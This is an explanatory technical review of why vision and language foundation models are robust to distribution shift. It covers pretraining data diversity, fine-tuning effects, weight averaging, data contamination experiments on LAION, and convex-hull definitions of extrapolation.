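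Adding a second source can therefore lower effective robustness to a particular shift, even though the model sees more varied images. Variety alone does not fully explain robustness, because each source's effect depends on the test. A developer who does not know which shift to expect might still prefer a mixture, since the best source for one shift may be a poor one for another.

### Quantity or diversity?

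Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict both of these results in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They found that the robustness of fine-tuned models depended mainly on the quantity of pretraining data. They used iWildCam, a dataset in which models must identify 182 species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The familiar test images come from the same cameras as the 129,000 training images, and the shifted ones come from other cameras. Networks pretrained on ImageNet are much more robust to this change than networks trained from scratch.

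Ramanujan and colleagues altered the pretraining data one property at a time. Pretraining on only 25,000 images gave a clear gain in robustness, while 5,000 images gave roughly none. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each gave the same robustness. Drawing each broad class from a third as many subclasses had no effect. Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though the final task was to identify animals. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into five lowered robustness, but it remained well above that of networks trained from scratch.

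Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "quantity". The earlier findings that Fang and colleagues cite concern larger or smaller random samples of the reference data, so any added images come from the same distribution. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the size of a separate pretraining set, whose images differ from the fine-tuning data. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. In their view, the size of a training set seems to affect robustness only when the data come from a different distribution.

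The set-ups differ in other ways too. Fang and colleagues wanted to explain the robustness of zero-shot CLIP models, whereas every model in the iWildCam study was fine-tuned on the task. A new camera location changes a photograph less than turning it into a sketch does. Most of the iWildCam comparisons also varied diversity only within natural photographs. When Ramanujan and colleagues compared pretraining on natural-looking images with pretraining on computer-generated fractals, the natural-looking images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals, so the kind of image matters when the difference is large enough.

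More pretraining data also stopped helping at some point. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images lay on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million. A modest number of natural images may thus provide most of what a model needs to handle new cameras. This may not hold for other tasks. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, pretrained models lie on the same line after fine-tuning as models trained from scratch. They could not identify which property of iWildCam makes the difference.

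### Irrelevant text and wrong text

A related question for language models is whether poor pretraining data do any harm. Developers usually discard most of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered samples of the archive, with sizes from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. It measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner collections.

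Small models did better with filtering. In the smallest sample, of about 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did better, if trained long enough, with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions. Even deliberately added junk did little lasting damage. Adding documents with their words in random order improved the predictions of a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, except at the largest amount, where the training runs were too short to tell. For the whole archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would do better than filtered text only with about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

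They suggest that a large enough model can process good and bad text separately, so the bad text does not interfere. They show how this could work in a simple linear model that must learn several tasks with clearly distinguishable inputs. If the model's rank r, which measures its capacity, is at least the number of tasks, it can learn them all perfectly apart from random noise. If r is too small, the tasks compete and the extra error is

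σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ values measure the strength of the patterns in the data, in descending order. The best such model keeps the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. One detail of the language experiments fits this account. The benefit of the shuffled documents disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no way to tell whether the rest will be shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues hypothesise that language models are highly resistant to covariate shift but that wrong or conflicting answers in the training data harm them. They expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. Such text may be too rare in Common Crawl to do much damage. In a small check covering four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that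 contradicted it by more than ten to one.

The experiments support only part of the hypothesis. Models trained on data that included strange text were tested on ordinary text, which is the reverse of the usual robustness problem. The experiments therefore show that irrelevant training text need not do harm, but not that a model can perform well on unfamiliar text in use. The results are compatible with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who measured robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy instead of overall performance.

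### Why pretraining cannot correct a misleading pattern

Training data can also mislead a model even when every label is correct. A spurious correlation is a pattern that links inputs to answers in the training data but does not hold elsewhere, such as cats mostly appearing indoors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked whether pretraining protects a fine-tuned model against such patterns, starting with a case simple enough to solve exactly.

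The case is logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, each label y is 1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w · x, where w is a list of weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights w_init and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the reference data:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w · x))

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The reference inputs all lie in a subspace W_ref with fewer than d dimensions, which means roughly that the fine-tuning data lack some kinds of variation. The loss also has a minimum, which rules out data that the model could separate perfectly by making its weights ever larger. With a suitable step size, fine-tuning then ends at

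w_final = w_ref* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W_ref)

The first term, w_ref*, lies within W_ref and depends only on the reference data. In the proof, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. Those inputs all lie in W_ref, so training never changes the part of w_init that is orthogonal to W_ref. Within W_ref, the loss has exactly one minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point.

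An invented example with two features shows both effects. Let y = 1 mean "dog" and y = −1 mean "cat". The first feature is 1 if the animal is outdoors and −1 if it is indoors. The second is 0 for a daytime photograph and 1 for a night one. Every reference photograph shows daylight, so W_ref is the horizontal axis. There are as many dogs as cats, and three-quarters of the dogs are outdoors and three-quarters of the cats indoors. The loss is then proportional to

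3 log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + log(1 + e^(w₁))

This is smallest when e^(w₁) = 3, so w₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The second feature is always 0, so w₂ doesn't affect the loss and keeps its initial value.

Suppose one model starts from random weights (0.3, −2) and another from pretrained weights (0.5, 0). The pretrained model's second weight is 0 because it learned from other photographs that darkness does not indicate the species. Fine-tuning changes the weights to (1.10, −2) and (1.10, 0). For a dog outdoors at night, with features (1, 1), the first model computes 1.10 − 2 = −0.90 and classifies it as a cat, while the pretrained model computes 1.10 and classifies it as a dog. Pretraining helped because the fine-tuning data left the second weight undetermined.

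Now suppose the new photographs all show daylight, but three-quarters of the dogs are indoors and three-quarters of the cats are outdoors. Both models have the same first weight, so both fall from 75% accuracy to 25%, and no choice of starting weights would have prevented this.

The theorem covers a linear model trained until it reaches the minimum. Deep networks also learn their own features, and developers often stop training earlier, so only experiments can show whether the same division holds for deep networks.

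### Tints, flips and sketches

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first created four artificial shifts from ImageNet. Two were in-support, meaning that the shifted images were all of kinds already present in the reference data. In one, half of the reference images had a tint specific to their class and the other half had a random tint, while all of the shifted images had random tints. In the other, half of the classes were rare in the reference data and common in the shifted data, and the rest were the reverse. The two out-of-support shifts used images of a kind absent from the reference data. One used tinted images after training on untinted ones, and the other used upside-down images.

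They fine-tuned CLIP and a second pretrained model in several ways and compared them with a network trained from scratch. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the unfamiliar tints and the upside-down images, but almost none to the two in-support shifts. Pretraining did help somewhat in one variation, where 90% of the reference images had the class-specific tint. Randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and a pretrained model may learn more from a few counterexamples than one trained from scratch.

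To study natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80% on ImageNet-V2.

They then sorted the shifted images by whether they looked like ImageNet images. For sketches and artistic renditions, the pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar-looking images than on the familiar-looking ones, even after the researchers adjusted for image difficulty. The comparison is uneven, though, because only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as familiar.

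ImageNet-V2 doesn't fit the rule as well. The sorting method classed 8,080 of its 10,000 images as out-of-support, but pretraining gave little effective robustness on those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models may lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because more of its images are hard, not because they look unfamiliar. If so, an image can count as out-of-support even when its unfamiliarity doesn't cause the errors.

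Pretraining can also make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture. Tennis balls are an ImageNet class but not a CIFAR-10 class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. In terms of the theorem, the part of w_init that fine-tuning does not change may be harmful.

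### Correcting the fine-tuning data

If pretraining enables a model to handle unfamiliar inputs, then the fine-tuning set may not need to be large or varied, as long as it is free of misleading patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to decide whether a person has blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue and will then tend to fail on blond men. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the worst of four groups: blond women, other women, blond men and other men.

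A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built sets of only 64 images, each made of 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each photograph. An image-editing model changed the hair in each copy to the opposite class and left everything else unchanged. Age and other features were therefore equally common in both classes. CLIP fine-tuned on one of these sets had high accuracy and high effective robustness, and was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset.

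Pretraining was still necessary for such a small set to work. Models trained from scratch on the corrected data were also robust for their accuracy, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained model also generalized better from women to men, who were absent from the 64 images. Balancing the numbers of blond and non-blond women worked too, though less well than editing the photographs.

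Developers can also correct a model after training. On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues retrained only a network's final layer on data balanced across world regions, then measured accuracy in the region where the model did worst. Pretraining and the balanced final layer each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, which suggests they repair different faults. Pretraining helped here, although Ramanujan and colleagues describe FMoW as a dataset where it does not. Measuring accuracy in the worst region may explain some of the difference.

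### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image networks on ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after each pass through the training data. The networks had been pretrained on collections of up to 300 million images. Effective robustness rose at first and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch never had a significant amount.

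The decline in robustness is easy to miss because accuracy can still rise on both ImageNet and the shifted data. The pretrained networks gained more on ImageNet than on the shifted data, so they returned to the usual relationship between the two accuracies in standard models. Their errors also became more like those of standard models. Near its peak robustness, one network correctly classified 237 images that every standard model in the comparison had got wrong, about 10% of all such images.

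Reducing forgetting during fine-tuning did not preserve effective robustness, although forgetting seems a likely explanation for its loss. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on its original task, ImageNet, fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original class labels and changing the order of easy and difficult examples also failed to preserve it.

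Fine-tuning does not always erode robustness. On iWildCam, Ramanujan and colleagues found no trend over the course of fine-tuning, and their pretrained networks kept their advantage. The amount of erosion can also depend on settings that barely affect ImageNet accuracy. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues found that a tenfold change in the learning rate used to fine-tune CLIP, which controls the size of each training step, changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8.

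### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ contains the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model, and α sets the balance between them. "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends α = 0.5 for developers who know nothing about the expected shift. Combining the weights produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original.

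The table gives their results for a large CLIP model whose whole network was fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column applies the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, β(x) = expit(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896).

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 5.9 points |
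| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 68.6% | −0.1 points |
| Averaged weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.9% | 1.8 points |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but lowered it on the other four shifted tests. The largest drop was on ImageNet-A, from 77.2% to 65.4%. The averaged model did better than the other two on ImageNet and on all five shifted tests. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning also made a smaller CLIP model less accurate on the shifted tests, lowering its average from 48.7% to 44.2%, even though its ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.4% to 75.9%.

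Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks works even though averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a network no better than chance. The fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. The two also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more accurate on each kind of image. On six further shifts, including new wildlife cameras and later satellite images, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on familiar data.

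These results explain why zero-shot CLIP does so well on ImageNet-V2 while none of the 55 models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested exceeded 1.80%. All 55 were fine-tuned on ImageNet, which removes CLIP's advantage of about 6 points. Such an advantage does not require language. Andreassen and colleagues found similar effective robustness in a network pretrained on labelled images. They used it without fine-tuning by matching its original classes to ImageNet's.

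Zero-shot models' advantage on ImageNet-V2 is harder to explain, because its images look so much like ImageNet's. One plausible reason is that models trained on ImageNet learn patterns peculiar to that dataset, which raise their ImageNet scores more than their ImageNet-V2 scores. A zero-shot model has not learned those patterns from ImageNet's training set. If that explains its advantage, fine-tuning on ImageNet would remove the advantage by teaching the model those patterns.

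## How much of the robustness comes from having seen the test domain?

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on drawings and paintings when researchers remove those styles from its training data, so its robustness to them comes largely from having trained on them. But CLIP does not need near copies of the test images, and it can recognise some objects in styles it was not trained on.

The main evidence comes from two experiments by a research group in Tübingen, whose results at first seem to contradict each other. Both used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, because OpenAI has not released the data used to train the original CLIP. The researchers removed duplicates from the collection, which halved its size with little loss of accuracy, and then trained CLIP models from scratch on different parts of it.

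### Removing near copies

A training set can contain the test items or near copies of them, which is called sample contamination. It can also contain the style or kind of data that the test was meant to hold back, even without copies of the items, which is called domain contamination.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied sample contamination. They compared images using an existing CLIP model, which represents each image as a list of numbers. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and it is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

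s_nn(t, D) = the largest value of s(t, x) over all images x in D

LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 0.04%. For ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, the figures were 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set.

CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with close matches in its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with duplicates. But a sketch of a common object in a typical pose is likely both to have close matches and to be easy to recognise, so this correlation does not prove that the matches raised accuracy.

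To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the close matches from LAION and retrained the model. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than that. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch of a teapot had a similarity of 0.6, they would delete a LAION sketch of a teapot with a similarity of 0.8 but keep a sketch of a kettle with a similarity of 0.55. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that the closest match to each test image was exactly as similar in the pruned collection as in ImageNet.

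| Test set whose close matches were deleted | Images deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Deleting the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on it by 5.4 points. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP's effective robustness fell from about 36 points to about 31. Applying the rule to each of the four test sets of photographs deleted fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that test set by less than half a point.

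Near copies therefore explain little of CLIP's robustness. But the experiment does not rule out broader coverage as an explanation, because it equalised only how similar the closest training image was to each test image, not how many training images were fairly similar. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to some test sketch was within 10% of the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point out that sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the data. They did not claim to have measured how CLIP performs on a style it has never seen, partly because they saw no clear way to define such a style. For example, a photograph of an object with a small sketch printed on it could count as a sketch or a photograph.

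Another of their results suggests that broad similarity to the tests matters a great deal. They trained a model on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets. It averaged 50.7% on those tests, the same as a model trained on all 200 million.

### Removing a whole style

The group then removed the style itself in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They classed sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images as "renditions". One annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Natural images keep fine detail such as wood grain, while renditions simplify or flatten it. Collages and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous.

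The researchers used 13,000 of these images to train domain classifiers, which predict an image's category. They set the threshold for natural images high enough that 98% of the images accepted from a separate labelled set were natural, which also excluded more than half of the natural images. They then applied this classifier to LAION to create LAION-Natural, a training set of about 57 million images. A second, equally strict classifier selected 16 million renditions.

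The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, the annotator labelled 22 as natural and 119 as ambiguous. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests for CLIP models each trained on about 57 million images.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
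| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it was 0.45 times as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, but no less accurate on photographs. It scored 21.98% on renditions in the original tests, which had not been cleaned of photographs, so those tests understated the loss.

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy without enlarging the training set, which is strong evidence that the lack of renditions caused the loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each training set, but missing objects are an unlikely cause because the model trained on LAION-Natural did well on photographs. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect similar results at larger scales.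 However, the original CLIP had about seven times as much data as their largest models.

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data brought its effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R much closer to that of models trained on ImageNet. It made little difference on three shifted sets of photographs, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so CLIP's advantage there doesn't come from having seen renditions. That advantage might still come from having seen similar photographs, since LAION-Natural probably contains many photographs of objects in odd positions and unusual settings.

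### Why the two experiments gave different answers

The pruning rule deleted only images that were too close to a particular test item, so most drawings stayed in the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their domain classifiers on the pruned collections and found at least 11 to 13 million clear renditions. About that many restored accuracy in the LAION-Natural experiment, although they made up a larger share of the data there. The models trained on the pruned data therefore still learned what drawings look like, even without the near copies.

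A model that has seen photographs of teapots and drawings of other things might recognise a drawing of a teapot by combining the two. This is compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may explain why pruning did so little damage.

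Kempf and colleagues tested the idea by controlling which objects and styles CLIP saw in training. They started with a collection of mostly photographs, then added images in five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images (very simple line drawings). They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same objects. The table gives the results for sketches.

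| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the test objects |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches only of other objects that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches only of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the test objects | 44.3% |

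Training on sketches of the test objects raised accuracy by 24.8 points over training mostly on photographs. Training on the four other styles, without any sketches from the collection, gave 10.6 of those points, or 43%. Adding the best choice of sketches of other objects raised the gain to 17.4 points, or 70% of the full gain. Much of what CLIP learns therefore carries over to a new style, but examples of the objects in that style still help.

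Unexpectedly, training on sketches of some of the possible answers made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the others than training on no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the objects it had already seen sketched. When they replaced those sketches with ones of objects outside the list of answers, accuracy rose by 8.8 points, which is consistent with this explanation. A little exposure to a new domain can therefore reduce accuracy if it covers only some of the possible answers.

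A CLIP model trained on some quickdraw images identified 50.7% of the objects it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of the others. Removing the style's name from the captions did not help. Kempf and colleagues measured which parts of the network responded to each image and found that CLIP processed quickdraw images more separately from other styles. As a result, what it learned about an object from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise a quickdraw version.

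The Freiburg training sets ranged from about half a million to 10 million images, all far smaller than LAION-Natural. But the larger experiment also found that some learning carries over, since CLIP trained without renditions still scored 17.81% on tests where random guessing would score below 1%. The classifier may have missed a few drawings, so this figure could slightly overstate what CLIP can learn from photographs alone.

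Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. The models had therefore learned features from photographs that were useful for drawings, although each added rendition helped much more than an added photograph. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the robustness from web-scale training an "illusion", which is too strong a word for this result, because a model that can learn a new style from fewer examples has learned something general, even if it does badly before it sees any.

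### Rare objects and new combinations

Coverage also matters for the objects in an image. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked how often a model must see a concept before it can recognise it. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture.

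Accuracy rose linearly as frequency rose exponentially. In symbols, accuracy is roughly

a + b · log₁₀(f)

where f is the number of training images that show the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same b points. If a model recognised 40% of images of an object it had seen 1,000 times, and b were 10, it would need 10,000 examples to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

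The pattern held for CLIP models of different sizes and designs, and similar patterns appeared in models that generate images. It also held after Udandarao and colleagues deleted the 50 million LAION images most similar to their test images. Overall accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for common concepts than for rare ones, so near copies cannot fully explain the pattern.

More than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted appeared very few times relative to the size of the web datasets used for pretraining. The researchers built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap narrowed for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet.

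Frequency may not cause the whole effect. Rare concepts are often harder to recognise, since telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds takes more detailed knowledge than telling a dog from a cat. Comparing the same concept across several pretraining datasets would help separate rarity from difficulty, but concepts that are rare in one dataset tend to be rare in the others. The correlations in concept frequency between datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97.

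These results make the term "zero-shot" misleading if it suggests that a model never saw the object in training. They are weaker evidence about robustness to drawings, because a drawing test usually keeps the same objects as the photographs and changes only the style.

Even if a model needs many examples of each object, it might not need to see every combination of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs and larger groups of objects. Each object in the test images and captions had appeared in the pretraining data, but the objects had never been counted together in one training example. CLIP had to find the image that matched a caption, or the caption that matched an image.

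CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when it searched for images, and slightly worse when it searched for captions. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the numbers of training examples that contain each of the n objects. If one object appeared a million times and another 100 times, f_avg would be 10,000, which is much closer to the rare object's count than the ordinary average of about 500,000. The rarest object therefore limits performance on the whole combination.

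Some of these supposedly new combinations had probably appeared in training images. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if the caption mentioned it, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa captioned "my dog" would not count as showing the two together. The result also concerns only objects, so it does not show that CLIP can combine an object with an unfamiliar style, and the quickdraw failure suggests that it sometimes cannot.

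### Similar images are not always well-learned images

After fine-tuning, the presence of similar images in the pretraining data predicts accuracy less well. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues studied CLIP models fine-tuned on several kinds of image and tested on another. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M. Accuracy rose only weakly with the similarity between the two.

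Alignment, a measure of how closely CLIP matched a test image to its correct label before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of a caption naming the label, such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuned models were almost always right on images with high alignment and almost always wrong on those with the lowest.

Teterwak and colleagues call the poorly aligned images "out-of-pretraining". Every fine-tuning method they tested did badly on these images, and recent methods did no better than older ones. Some methods did better than a model trained on the test domain when the images were well aligned.

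The study calls an image "out-of-pretraining" when it gets a low score, which means that the pretrained model matched it badly to its label. The pretraining data may still have included thousands of similar images with uninformative captions, or the image may be hard to classify. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning rarely fixes the pretrained model's failures, but not whether missing data caused them.

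Researchers have begun to build new training methods on the LAION-Natural result. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that a standard technique for making a network's features ignore style left CLIP less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its own method trains the network to recognise style and the final classification step to ignore it. With this method, accuracy fell less steeply as the test data became more unfamiliar.

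### How far do the results apply to language models?

The image results apply only partly to language models. Pretraining data matter more than network design for both kinds of model, and a language model does badly on a subject that its developers remove from the data. But the closest text experiments removed knowledge as well as a kind of writing, so they separate the effect of having seen the test domain from the effect of broad pretraining less cleanly than LAION-Natural does.

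In *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), members of the Tübingen group compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability, on several datasets. For models with the same pretraining data, the loss on one dataset closely predicted the loss on another. The relation was

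L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models with those pretraining data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the pretraining data moved models onto a clearly different curve, while changing the network's size or replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, hardly moved them. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's training distribution mattered far more than its training method. But *LLMs on the Line* points out that language research lacks the matched pairs of familiar and shifted tests that image researchers have. The paper shows that pretraining data determine how performance carries over from one dataset to another, but not whether they do so through general features or through coverage of the tests.

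The nearest equivalent to removing all drawings is removing a whole subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the pretraining text of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of their filter removed whole documents about medicine, and the other also caught medical words and passages in documents on other subjects. Their largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

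When Rathi and Radford removed only whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they filtered individual words, it did only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The medical passages scattered through the remaining documents had thus taught the first model a good deal, much as the surviving drawings seem to have done for CLIP in the image experiments.

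A drawing of a dog shows a familiar object in a new style, so knowledge from photographs could be enough to recognise it. But a medical exam asks for facts, most of which even a highly capable model could not work out from texts on other subjects. A closer equivalent to LAION-Natural would remove a form of writing, such as dialogue, while keeping the facts that the test requires in other forms.

The evidence on near copies differs between text and images. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that set the same task as a test item in different words, or that supply the method needed to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the later training data. They found such equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming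 exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. The usual methods for removing test items from training data look mainly for matching strings, and no single method caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half. When they mixed reworded problems into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, which they estimate is realistic, accuracy on the held-out problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that were similar but not equivalent to MuSR problems barely helped.

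The gain extended to problems with no equivalents in the training data, so it looks more like domain contamination than the copying of individual answers. The model seems to have learned how to handle the kind of problem found in MuSR. It is harder to tell whether its general reasoning also improved. Its score on a related test of detective stories did not rise, but at 28% it was already close to the 24% expected from guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show a modest gain.

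## Do foundation models interpolate or extrapolate?

The answer depends on the definition. Broadly, to interpolate is to predict between known examples, and to extrapolate is to predict beyond them. The coverage explanation implies that foundation models do well because they mostly interpolate. But under the best-known geometric definition, almost every new input is an extrapolation, even an ordinary photograph from the same source as the training data. Other definitions count the same photograph as interpolation. In small image classifiers, distance from the training data predicts errors better than the geometric definition does, but distance is misleading when a model has learned a general rule.

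### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that a model interpolates when a new point lies inside or on the hull of the training points, and extrapolates otherwise. (Some researchers also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data perfectly, which is different.) An image is one point with one coordinate for each pixel value, so a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates.

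The number of training points needed to surround a new one grows extremely fast with the number of dimensions. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the threshold for N independent samples from a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions. As n grows, the probability that a new sample falls inside the hull tends to

0 if N ≤ e^((1/2 − ε)n), and 1 if N ≥ e^((1/2 + ε)n)

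for any small positive ε. The threshold is therefore roughly e^(n/2). In 10 dimensions this is about 148 samples. In 100 dimensions it is about 5 × 10²¹, or 13 trillion times the number of images that OpenAI used to train CLIP.

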